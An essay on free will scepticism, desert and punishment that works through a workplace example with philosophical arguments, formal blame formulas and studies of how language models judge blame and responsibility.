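Forward-looking blame and basic desert usually lead to similar responses, but they differ in unusual cases. If Ana has already confessed, apologised and changed, Ben has little left to achieve by blaming her, whereas someone who believes in basic desert could say that she still deserves some blame. If confronting her in front of the team would only make her more secretive, Pereboom's view gives Ben a reason to do it privately or not at all. A machine advising Ben could estimate how well each approach would serve the three aims, but it could not work out from those estimates what Ana deserves.

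Ana can also take charge of repairing the project. Waller distinguishes this "take-charge responsibility" from deserving blame. Someone who agrees to organise a conference has take-charge responsibility for it, but whether she deserves blame if a snowstorm keeps the speakers away is a separate question.

### Punishment without retribution

Retributivists justify punishment by saying that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and sceptics about free will can't use that justification. Giving it up would matter a great deal in the United States, where the American Law Institute revised its model criminal code to make desert the main principle of sentencing.

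Free will sceptics can still justify punishment by its power to deter. The usual objection is that punishing an innocent man or giving a shoplifter twenty years could also deter crime, so deterrence could justify those punishments too. Defenders answer that such punishments would hardly ever do more good than harm in practice, and that nobody should trust a state to identify the exceptions. Their answer makes injustice unlikely, but many people want a theory that rules it out.

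Jean Hampton argued in 1984 that punishment should teach the wrongdoer why the act was wrong, so that she avoids it for moral reasons and not just from fear. Pereboom doubts that this works with adults, because most criminals already know their society's moral code and are harder to change than children.

### The quarantine model

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso prefer to compare dangerous criminals with people who carry dangerous diseases. Their argument has four steps:

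1. Criminals don't deserve to suffer for what they do, because nobody has the free will that this would require.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases aren't responsible for being ill in any sense.
3. It is still sometimes permissible to quarantine carriers, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For the same reason, it can be permissible to detain a dangerous criminal even though he doesn't deserve it.

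Pereboom and Caruso base their quarantine model on the right of self-defence, not on the greatest total good. The state therefore may not treat a criminal more harshly than the danger requires, and the same limit protects the carrier of a disease. Minor offences may justify nothing more than monitoring, just as mild illnesses don't justify quarantine. For Ana, the model would probably allow her firm to have someone check her work.

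A society that quarantines people to protect others owes them an attempt at a cure, so it also owes detained criminals a serious attempt at rehabilitation. The state may continue to detain someone who can never be safely released, but it may not make his life more miserable than protecting others requires. Caruso adds that public health is mainly about prevention, so he would put more effort into education, mental health care and reducing the social injustices that lead to crime.

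All this would change most prisons considerably. Some people may object that the model allows too much detention, and others that it allows too little hardship.

### Detaining people who have done nothing

The model rules out detaining scapegoats, because an innocent man threatens nobody and so nobody can detain him in self-defence. The difficult case is someone who is dangerous but has not yet committed a crime. Doctors quarantine a carrier before he infects anybody, and the same reasoning seems to let the police detain a dangerous man before he attacks anybody.

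Caruso has replied that liberty matters a great deal and that nobody can predict violence well enough to justify this. The arithmetic supports his second point. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 will commit a serious assault, and that a program correctly identifies 90 per cent of them and clears 90 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 dangerous people and 990 harmless ones. If the police detained everyone it flagged, eleven out of twelve detainees would be harmless.

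This reply depends on how good the predictions are. If a program could identify future attackers with near certainty, supporters of the model would have to accept some restraint on people who had done nothing wrong. The retributivist answer, that nobody deserves punishment for a crime he hasn't committed, is more secure. But most retributivists also allow the state to detain people with severe mental illness who are about to hurt someone, so they don't think desert is the only ground for detention.

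The model has the opposite problem with people who have done something terrible and are no longer dangerous. In his foreword to *Just Deserts*, a 2021 debate between Caruso and the compatibilist Daniel Dennett, Pereboom describes a man who murders everyone else on a remote island. He can't reform, he can't leave and nobody will ever visit. Punishing him would protect no one. Anyone who still feels he deserves it believes in basic desert, and Caruso thinks this belief is widespread. Sceptics have to say the feeling is mistaken.

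### Funishment

In 2011 Saul Smilansky argued that scepticism about desert would be self-defeating in practice. If criminals don't deserve hardship and society locks them up for the benefit of others, it should compensate them for what they lose. Detention would have to be as pleasant as possible, like a secure five-star hotel. Smilansky called this "funishment". It would be extremely expensive and deter hardly anyone, so crime would rise and society would have to detain even more people this way. He concluded that even sceptics would not want to live under such a system.

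Neil Levy replied in 2012 that compensation needn't cost nearly so much or destroy deterrence. Losing one's freedom is unpleasant even in comfortable surroundings. Defenders of the quarantine model can add that a city only has to avoid harming quarantined patients more than necessary, and doesn't have to put them in luxury hotels.

I think this answers the charge that sceptics must house prisoners in hotels, but not the worry about deterrence. Suppose decent, minimal detention led to more crime than harsh detention. The state would have to either accept more victims or make prisoners more miserable to frighten other people. The second option uses some people for others' benefit, which Pereboom and Caruso wanted to avoid. Whether sceptics ever face that choice depends on how much harshness deters crime, and neither side can settle that by argument.

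### Treating people as responsible

Another objection is that quarantine is an insult. In 1968 Herbert Morris argued that people have a right to be punished instead of treated, because punishment respects their choices. A prisoner with a fixed sentence knows what he did and when he will get out, but a patient can be held until experts say he is better, even if that never happens.

Sceptics can answer part of this. They think most offenders respond to reasons, so they can argue with a detained man, ask him to account for himself and expect an apology, none of which would make sense with a virus. But the length of his detention still depends on the danger he poses, not on what he did. A petty thief who showed every sign of becoming violent could spend longer in detention than a murderer who showed none. The rule against unnecessary harm doesn't prevent this. A sceptic who wants fixed sentences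 needs another reason for them, such as limiting the power of the people who assess danger.

Dennett makes the same point in *Just Deserts*. He says there is a large difference between a madman whom the state removes for public safety and a culprit whom it restrains and then punishes, and that any defensible system of government must respect that difference.

### Dennett's case for keeping desert

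Dennett separates control from causation. To control something, he says, one has to monitor what it does and adjust one's interventions. Ana's past caused her to be who she is, but it doesn't control her, because it can't monitor and correct her. The neuroscientists in Pereboom's first case do control Professor Plum. If Ana had a roughly normal childhood, her past made her someone who can control herself. This was luck, and she can take no credit for it, but now that she can control herself, other people may hold her accountable for doing so.

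Dennett then argues that we need desert because people have to be able to rely on each other. If you make him a promise and break it without an excuse, he will blame you, and he thinks you deserve some negative consequence. In his view, people understand that others will hold them to account and tacitly accept this as a condition of their political freedom. He compares it to sport. A footballer who commits a foul deserves the penalty. The game would not survive without penalties, and nobody proposes to abolish them on the grounds that footballers lack ultimate free will.

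Dennett also rejects retributivism, which he calls "a hopeless muddle", so Caruso wonders what they disagree about. Caruso accepts that people who can respond to reasons differ in important ways from people who can't. But he denies that this difference could make anyone deserve to suffer regardless of the consequences, because nobody ultimately controls what they are like. If Dennett isn't defending that kind of desert, Caruso doubts that "desert" is the right word.

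Pereboom suggests a way to understand Dennett's position. A referee awards a penalty because of the foul, without asking whether this particular penalty will do any good, but the rule exists because it makes the game better. Judges could work the same way, looking only at what the defendant did, while the purpose of the system as a whole is safety. The defendant would then deserve the sentence, but not in the basic sense.

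Basing desert on rules has the practical advantage of protecting innocent people. Suppose Ana's firm gives a formal warning to anyone who hides an error that endangers a colleague. Her manager can't warn an innocent employee to set an example, however well that might work, because that employee didn't break the rule. But this advantage depends on the firm having a good rule. If a harsher rule would prevent more harm, an account of desert based only on consequences gives the firm no reason to reject it. People also can't leave society the way players can leave a football game.

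Pereboom thinks the two men are quite close on the basics, and I agree. A machine's designers should still be careful with the word "deserve". If a program tells Ana that she "deserves" a warning, she may think it means that her suffering would be good in itself. It would be clearer to say that the firm's rule requires a warning and explain why the rule exists.

### A sanction that a machine could calculate

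Suppose the firm considers suspending Ana without pay. The suspension would lower her well-being by 5 points and prevent a 3-point loss for other people, because fewer employees would hide errors in future. How much should her 5-point loss count?

If the machine gives Ana's suffering a weight of w and everyone else's well-being a weight of 1, the net benefit of suspending her is 3 − 5w, which is positive only if w is below 0.6.

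A sceptic who thinks wrongdoing doesn't make anyone's suffering matter less will set w at 1. The suspension then does 2 points more harm than good, so he will look for a less harmful measure. A retributivist may set w at zero if he thinks Ana has lost her claim to have this suffering counted, or below zero if he thinks deserved suffering is good in itself.

Suppose the firm could instead have a colleague review Ana's work for six months. This would cost her 1 point and spare others 2.5.

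| Measure | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 | w = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension (3 − 5w) | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Review of her work (2.5 − w) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

When the weight w is 0.5, the suspension does more good than harm, but the review is much better. The suspension is better than the review only when w is below 0.125. A machine that checked only whether w was below 0.6 would punish Ana too readily.

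The formula is too simple for either side. Suppose a third measure, dismissal with a ruinous reference, would cost Ana 20 points and spare others 3.1. At a weight of zero it beats the suspension by 0.1, so the machine would ruin her for that tiny gain. At −0.2 it scores 7.1, and anything worse for Ana that spared others as much would score higher still.

Few retributivists would accept this, because they think punishment should be proportionate to the wrong. To represent their view, the machine needs a limit on deserved suffering. Suppose Ana deserves 2 points of suffering, each deserved point adds 0.2 to the total, and any suffering beyond the limit counts fully against the measure. The suspension now scores 3 + 0.4 − 3, or 0.4, the dismissal −14.5 and the review 2.7. A retributivist who thinks Ana deserves only a little suffering therefore chooses the review, as the sceptic does. But he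 can't justify the figure of 2, since nobody has a method for converting a wrong into points of suffering.

The sceptic's sum also leaves out people's rights. Suppose the firm could frighten everyone by publicly blaming an innocent colleague, which would harm him by 2 points and benefit others by 3. With w at 1, the machine would recommend it. Pereboom and Caruso would forbid it because the colleague threatens nobody, but no value of w can express that rule. The machine would have to check whether the firm may impose anything on him at all, and whether something milder would be enough, before it added up harms and benefits.

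Self-defence is another difficulty for setting w at 1. Most people think a woman may break both an attacker's arms if this is the only way to save one of her own. If they are right, the attacker's suffering counts for less than hers, and a sceptic who relies on self-defence might give Ana's suffering a weight below 1 without believing in desert. He would then have to explain why someone who isn't to blame for being a threat should lose any protection.

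### Does disbelief in free will change how people behave?

Smilansky doubts free will, but he thinks society should keep the illusion because losing it would threaten morality. Other sceptics want to tell people the truth, partly because they think belief in free will encourages revenge. Psychologists have tried to test both claims.

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reported two experiments on cheating. In the first, 30 students read a passage by the scientist Francis Crick, which for some said that free will is an illusion and for the rest discussed consciousness. They then did 20 sums on a computer and were told that, because of a fault, each answer would appear unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let an average of 14 answers appear, and the others let about 10 appear.

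People who let an answer appear may just have been passive, so the second experiment required them to cheat actively. Some of the 122 students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". They then took a test, marked it themselves, shredded it and paid themselves a dollar for each answer they claimed was correct. Students who had read deterministic statements took more money than those who had read neutral statements or ones in favour of free will, and more than students whose tests the experimenter had marked.

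Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much money each group had taken. They divided this by the number of people in the group and analysed the averages as though they had a separate figure for each student. This makes the result look more certain than it was.

In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat these results in five studies with 2,499 people, using the same or very similar materials. Their attempts were "largely unsuccessful". Three studies measured cheating, and the other two tested only whether the statements changed people's beliefs. The researchers registered their plans for four of the studies in advance. Thomas Nadelhoffer has argued for telling the public the truth about free will, so he may have welcomed this result, but an earlier replication by a large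 group of psychologists had also failed.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022). They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The effects on cheating in the two original experiments were 0.88 and 0.84.

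| Effect of material attacking free will on | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correction for bias towards small, striking studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour in general | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Punishing others | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

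The last column has two figures where two methods of correction gave different answers. People's beliefs did change a little, but small studies tended to find large effects on behaviour and large studies tended to find none. We would expect this pattern if researchers had left their unsuccessful studies unpublished.

The experiments don't rule out that beliefs about free will affect behaviour. Only eight of them measured cheating and only nine measured punishment, and Genschow and colleagues warn that the corrections are unreliable with so few. A change of 0.29 in belief may also be too small to affect behaviour, and it seemed to fade even during the experiment.

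The material may not have tested scepticism properly either. It made people more inclined to believe in fate, which sceptics don't defend, and less inclined to believe that the mind is separate from the body. Belief in a separate mind may matter more for kindness than belief in free will. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* lists a 2023 study by Genschow in which people who believed in free will were more willing to help others, as an earlier study had found. But according to the 2023 study's title, belief in a separate mind was the better predictor. These correlations don't show that either belief makes people helpful.

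The hope that disbelief in free will would make people less vengeful has similar support. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues found that people with weaker belief in free will were less retributive, though just as willing to punish for its effects. Reading popular articles about the brain or taking a university course on it also reduced support for retribution. But across the nine experiments on punishment, the average effect was small and could easily have been due to chance. On this evidence, a chat assistant has little reason to hide the sceptics' arguments from Ana for fear that she will behave worse, and it shouldn't expect them to make Ben more forgiving.

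None of these experiments can show what would happen if a whole society stopped believing in free will for generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws a comparison with religion. People long predicted that morality would collapse if belief in God declined, but it hasn't collapsed in the societies that have become more secular.

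## Can a machine work out how much someone is to blame?

Suppose Ana hid her error and the firm has since dismissed Ben. Even people who doubt that anyone deserves to suffer may want to know how much she is to blame, and computer scientists have proposed formulas for calculating this. The formulas require the machine to know what would have happened if she had reported the error, which is an awkward requirement if determinism is true.

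### Changing one equation

A structural causal model gives the machine a way to answer. It is a set of equations saying how each variable depends on others, together with some background variables whose values come from outside the model. A small model of Ana's case needs two background variables. One is Ana's state of mind, including her character and her fears. The other is Ben's position at the firm, which can be safe, exposed or hopeless. The model then has two equations:

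- Ana hides or reports the error, depending on her state of mind.
- Ben loses his job if his position is hopeless, or if it is exposed and Ana hides the error. Otherwise he keeps it.

The background variables determine all the others, so the model is deterministic. Suppose Ana's state of mind leads her to hide the error and Ben's position is exposed, so he loses his job. To find out what would have happened if she had reported it, the machine deletes the first equation, sets her action to "report", keeps the other equations and the background variables the same, and solves the model again. In the new solution, Ben keeps his job.

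A program can now evaluate the claim "Ana could have acted otherwise", but only in a weak sense. The calculation shows what would have followed if Ana had reported the error, not that she was able to report it in that state of mind, which is what incompatibilists want to know. A program could also delete the equation for an epileptic seizure and work out what would have happened without it, even though the person having the seizure couldn't have chosen to prevent it.

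In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) count an act as intended only if the person had at least two possible actions, which rules out the seizure. But the modeller has to list the possible actions. They admit that a man with a gun to his head has a choice in some models and none in others. They also set aside the dispute about determinism and assume that people always have choices. If Ana was too terrified even to try to confess, the modeller has to decide whether "report" belongs on her list.

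### Cause, responsibility and blame

The obvious test of whether an act caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when something else was ready to produce the same result. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have shattered anyway, so by the obvious test her throw didn't shatter it. Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by letting the machine change other facts as well. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have depended on Suzy, so her throw can count as a cause. (Further conditions stop Billy's throw from counting too.)

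Chockler and Halpern's 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame* made responsibility a matter of degree. They count the smallest number of other facts, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five of his voters would have to switch sides before any single remaining vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility for the victory is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters has a responsibility of 1 because each could have changed the result alone, and the five who voted against him have none.

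Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knew them. A person's degree of blame is the responsibility she could have expected to bear, given what she believed before she acted. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

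We can match Ana's beliefs by supposing she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Ben's position was hopeless, a 25 per cent chance that it was exposed and a 70 per cent chance that it was safe. This gives him a 0.30 chance of dismissal if she hides the error and 0.05 if she reports it. Hiding it causes his dismissal only if his position is exposed, so her degree of blame is 0.25. Her responsibility is either 1 or 0, and the firm may never find out which.

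After Ben's dismissal, everyone knows that his position wasn't safe. The probability that Ana caused the dismissal rises to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use what a person believed before the act, what she believed after it, or what she should have believed. Ana's degree of blame could therefore be 0.25 under one theory and 0.83 under another.

Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They accept that a moral judgement needs both.

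### What reporting would have cost her

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula brings in the alternatives. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and he did nothing. His choice made all the difference to whether Tom died, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die. The formula therefore reduces blame when the alternative would have been costly:

blame = δ × (N − c)/N

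Here δ is how much more likely the act made the bad outcome than the alternative would have, and c is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. Either one counts as zero if it would otherwise be negative. N determines how much costs matter, and it must be larger than the cost of any available action. If there are several alternatives, the machine uses the one that gives the highest blame.

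Ana raised Ben's chance of dismissal from 0.05 to 0.30 by hiding the error, so δ is 0.25. Reporting it would have lowered her well-being by 3 points. If N is 10, her blame is 0.25 × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.175.

Those 3 points don't include her feelings about being ahead of Ben. Reporting the error would take her from 6 points ahead of him to 2 behind, a change of 8. If her envy and pride coefficients are 0.1 each, that change lowers her utility by another 1.6. Her total loss is then 4.6, and her blame falls to 0.135.

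### Should wounded pride count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow emotional costs and let the modeller choose which to include. There is a good case for including some, because confessing takes more courage for a frightened person than for a calm one, and most people would blame the frightened person a little less for not confessing.

But if comparative pride counts as a cost, the vainer Ana is, the less she is to blame. With coefficients of 0.25 each, the cost to her of reporting the error would be 7 and her blame would be only 0.075. Her wish to be above Ben would then partly excuse her for putting him at risk. Harsanyi refused to count this kind of wish when adding up people's interests, and it seems even less suitable as an excuse for harming the person it is directed against.

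A modeller could compromise by counting the pain of trailing Ben but not the lost pleasure of leading him. This would count only 0.4 of the 1.6 units, the part that comes from being 2 points behind, and leave out the 1.2 that come from losing a 6-point lead.

| What counts as a cost of reporting | Cost | Blame if N = 5 | Blame if N = 10 | Blame if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own well-being | 3 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.243 |
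| Also the pain of trailing Ben | 3.4 | 0.080 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Also the lost pleasure of leading him | 4.6 | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.239 |

The formula also counts Ana's pride, which can lower her blame, but not her concern for Ben, which could raise it. If her C is 0.7, Ben's gain of 5 points would be worth 3.5 units to her. Subtracting that would reduce the net cost of reporting from 4.6 to 1.1 and raise her blame to about 0.22. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require every item on the list of costs to make the action worse for the agent, so her concern for Ben can't be included.

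A machine that leaves comparative pride out of its blame calculation should still estimate it, because the estimate helps predict what Ana will do next time. Losing her achievement pride is easier to accept as a loss that counts, since that pride doesn't depend on Ben doing badly.

### Choices that the modeller makes

N affects blame more than pride does. In the first row of the table, changing N raises Ana's blame from 0.100 to 0.243, though her actions stay the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the choice of N somewhat subjective and expect it to vary with the situation. A firm that wanted to assign Ana more blame could choose a large N.

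Ana's blame also depends on which alternatives are listed. Suppose she could have quietly corrected the error over a weekend, losing 1 point and reducing Ben's risk to 0.05. Her blame is then 0.25 × 9/10, or 0.225. It has risen from 0.175 only because somebody added an option that Ana herself may not have considered. If the modeller decides she was too frightened to do anything but hide the error, her blame is zero.

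Ana's beliefs are a third problem. If she had persuaded herself that her silence left Ben with a risk of only 0.10, δ would be 0.05 and her blame 0.035. People who want to think well of themselves have a motive to believe such things. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would let a judge use the beliefs a person should have had. Their example is a doctor who harms a patient because he was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. This is sensible, but the machine then needs a standard for what Ana should have believed, which the formula doesn't supply.

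The formula also doesn't measure how bad the outcome was. If hiding the error had raised Ben's chance of missing lunch by 0.25, and the cost of reporting it were the same, Ana's blame for his missed lunch would also be 0.175. A modeller could choose a different N for more serious harms, but that would be another judgement made outside the formula.

Blame is also hard to assign in groups. Suppose many fishermen exhaust a fishery, and each correctly believed that the others would overfish whatever he did. None of them could have saved the fish by fishing less on his own, so each man's blame is close to zero. If the machine treats them as a single agent, the group's blame is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the earlier definition of responsibility could help divide the group's blame among its members, but they leave the details to future research.

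### What does 0.175 measure?

A retributivist and a free will sceptic would agree on the arithmetic behind 0.175 but could interpret the number differently. The retributivist could read it as the degree to which Ana deserves to suffer, while the sceptic could read it as a measure of how readily she put a colleague at risk, and so of how closely the firm should check her work.

The figure depends on what she believed and what she could have done when she chose, not on how useful blaming her would be. So it stays at 0.175 if she later confesses and changes, even though blaming her would then achieve much less. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that a person can be blameworthy even when blaming her would be counterproductive, or when the critic is guilty of the same thing.

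That doesn't show that the figure measures basic desert, even though desert also depends on what the person did and understood, because the formula contains no premise that connects blame with suffering. Someone who wanted to punish Ana in proportion to her blame would have to decide how many points of well-being to take from her for a blame figure of 0.175, and the formula would work equally well if the answer were none.

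Some philosophers have thought of blame as a kind of grading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports T. M. Scanlon's objection that being blamed is often a burden, while a bad grade is not in itself a burden. A number in Ana's file is at most a grade, and it becomes blame in Scanlon's sense only when somebody holds it against her.

### How people assign blame

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe propose a "path model" of how people blame someone. An observer first notices that something has gone wrong and asks whether a person caused it. If so, he asks whether she did it intentionally. If she did, he considers her reasons and blames her least if they justify the act. If she didn't, he asks whether she had an obligation to prevent what happened and whether she could have.

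Ana's case involves both paths. She hid the error on purpose, so her reasons matter. But she may not have wanted Ben to lose his job, so an observer would also ask whether she should have prevented his dismissal and whether she could have.

The formula accounts for whether Ana could have prevented it, but not for her obligations. Suppose a temporary worker from another department found the error and kept quiet, with the same beliefs about Ben's risk and the same 3 points to lose. The worker's blame would also be 0.175. Most people would blame Ana more, because it was her error and her project.

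The formula also leaves out Ana's reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, and their definition distinguishes a frightened Ana from a spiteful one. Suppose her envy and pride coefficients are 0.1 each and her own well-being would have been 10 whatever she did. With a C of 0.7, she would have reported the error, because reporting would be worth 16.5 to her and hiding it 14. She was protecting herself and didn't intend to harm Ben. With a C of 0.1, she would still have hidden it, by 11.6 to 11.1, because she would prefer Ben to be worse off, so harming him was one of her aims. Yet both versions of Ana get a blame of 0.175, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no rule for combining intention with blame.

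A machine that followed the path model would distinguish between the two women at the step where it considers their reasons. But the model describes only how people judge, not whether they judge well. Researchers also disagree about the order of the steps. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) argued that each step builds on the one before, since nobody needs to ask about intention if no person caused the event. Spellman replied in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the process may run in both directions and repeat.

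People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad, a pattern named after Joshua Knobe. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites human ratings of intention that averaged 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. The study found the same bias in language models, and it was stronger after fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. A model with this bias might decide that Ana meant to harm Ben partly because the outcome was bad for him.

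### Language models as judges

A chat assistant reads the story and gives an opinion, normally without calculating δ or following Malle's steps. Researchers have recently compared such opinions with people's.

In the broadest test, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 7,639 questions about how responsible or blameworthy somebody was. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell, and the platoon leader picks the one where he knows cleaners are working. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the human judges 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

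The human judges were two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed, so the models did this badly even where the experts were not divided. Most models chose the right level less often for blame than for responsibility, although they were better at ranking people by blame. An assistant's judgment that Ana is more to blame than her manager may therefore be more reliable than its judgment of how much she is to blame.

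Yu and colleagues also looked inside five small models for five factors that psychologists think affect blame. They could usually read from a model's activations whether a person had acted intentionally and whether he had an obligation to prevent the harm. When they strengthened or weakened either of these signals, all five models' judgements shifted in the direction the theory predicts. Whether the person could have prevented the harm had the least consistent effect. By contrast, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula relies on what the person could have prevented and ignores intention and obligation.

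*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas and found close agreement only where people largely agreed with one another. Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons for 500 cases and found that models weighed considerations such as harm, excuses and what someone deserves differently from people.

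### Who tells the story, and about whom

A judge of blame should give the same verdict when the facts are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each story without changing the underlying conflict and gave the versions to four models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

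Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is hardly more than chance, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they were given the same story again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. The format of the question mattered most. Two structured ways of asking for a verdict produced matching answers only 67.6 per cent of the time. If Ana describes the quarrel herself, she may get a different verdict than her manager would by describing it in the third person.

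Ana's sex may matter too. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, swapped the genders in 11,270 conflicts from the same forum and tested four models. Most verdicts stayed the same, but the ones that changed consistently favoured women. Making the person being judged a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9 to 52 per cent, while making the other party a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. These models would therefore be less likely to blame Ana because she is a woman and because Ben, whom she endangered, is a man.

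Emotion can also affect how a model judges blame. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models steered towards anger tended to assign more blame and harsher punishments when they reasoned before answering, much as angry people do. Without that reasoning, the effect weakened or reversed in some models.

### Missing the rivalry

To judge Ana's reasons, a machine has to estimate her motives, and models seem to underestimate unattractive motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it. Five models and two groups of people rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales.

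The models mostly agreed with people about which choices showed better character. But on average they rated the doctor's self-interest 0.91 points lower than people did, his competitive motives (a wish to harm a colleague) 1.07 points lower, and his wish to help others 1.13 points higher. When the doctor reported the fraud, people became more suspicious that he was competing with someone, but the models showed no consistent change.

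People may be too cynical, and nobody can check the motives of an imaginary doctor. But the result resembles GPT-4's overestimate of how much people give away in the dictator game, where the researchers knew what people had done. An assistant with this tendency could judge Ana's act much as her colleagues would and still miss her rivalry with Ben.

### From blame to consequences

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested how models use their own judgements of responsibility. In the test, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. On a five-point scale, people rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.42 on average, and 19 versions of 12 models rated it at 4.43.

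People and models stopped agreeing when they had to choose who got the kidney. People gave it to the patient without the bad habit 67.6 per cent of the time. Models that reasoned first did so 9.4 per cent of the time and the others 24.7 per cent, and most models tended to choose at random. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Most of the models that had rated the patient highly responsible acknowledged this in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

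The models' ratings also depended more than people's did on whether the patient could have known the risks. When he had no access to the information, people's ratings hardly changed, but the models' ratings fell sharply. In this respect the models are closer than people are to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which assigns little blame to someone who had no reason to expect harm.

Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that people are right about the kidney, and a free will sceptic would probably agree with the models' answers. The danger for Ana is that her manager sees an assistant agree with him about her responsibility and assumes, without asking separately, that it also agrees about what the firm should do to her.

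## How should a machine judge while the free will question is unsettled?

Ana's firm can't wait for philosophers to agree about free will before it decides what to do about her. Any program that advises the firm has to handle the possibility that she deserves to suffer, even if only by ignoring it.

### Betting on desert

One way is for the program to give each moral theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The program scores an option by how good it would be if each theory were true, multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected moral value, and the program recommends the option with the highest total. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

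Take the unpaid suspension, which would cost Ana 5 points and spare other people 3. Let p be the credence that she deserves to suffer in the basic sense, and suppose that desert, if it is real, reduces the weight of her suffering to zero. The suspension is then worth 3 if she deserves it and 3 − 5, or −2, if she doesn't. Its expected value is:

3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

This is positive once p is above 0.4, so a program that assigned basic desert a probability slightly below 0.5 could still recommend the suspension. If deserved suffering is a positive good that counts at half the weight of ordinary well-being, Ana's 5 points add 2.5 to the total. The suspension is then worth 5.5 if she deserves it, and the threshold falls to about 0.27.

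The suspension also has to beat the six-month review of her work, which would cost her 1 point and spare others 2.5.

| What a point of deserved suffering is worth | Suspension beats doing nothing if p is above | Suspension beats the review if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| +0.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| +20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The last row shows the problem with the method. If a theory makes deserved suffering valuable enough, it will determine the result even when the program is almost certain the theory is false. A limit on how much suffering Ana deserves would help, but someone would still have to choose between 0.5 and 20. Retributivists and sceptics don't share a scale for comparing a point of deserved suffering with a point of ordinary well-being, and the method doesn't supply one.

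### What philosophers believe

The program also needs a value for p, and expert opinion is the obvious source. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 1,758 philosophers answered a question about free will.

| View | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% |
| Other answers | 11.4% |

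The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because a few people chose more than one view. Opinion was fairly steady between 2009 and 2020. According to the survey's website, support for compatibilism in comparable departments rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, while support for the view that there is no free will fell from 12.2 to 10.0 per cent.

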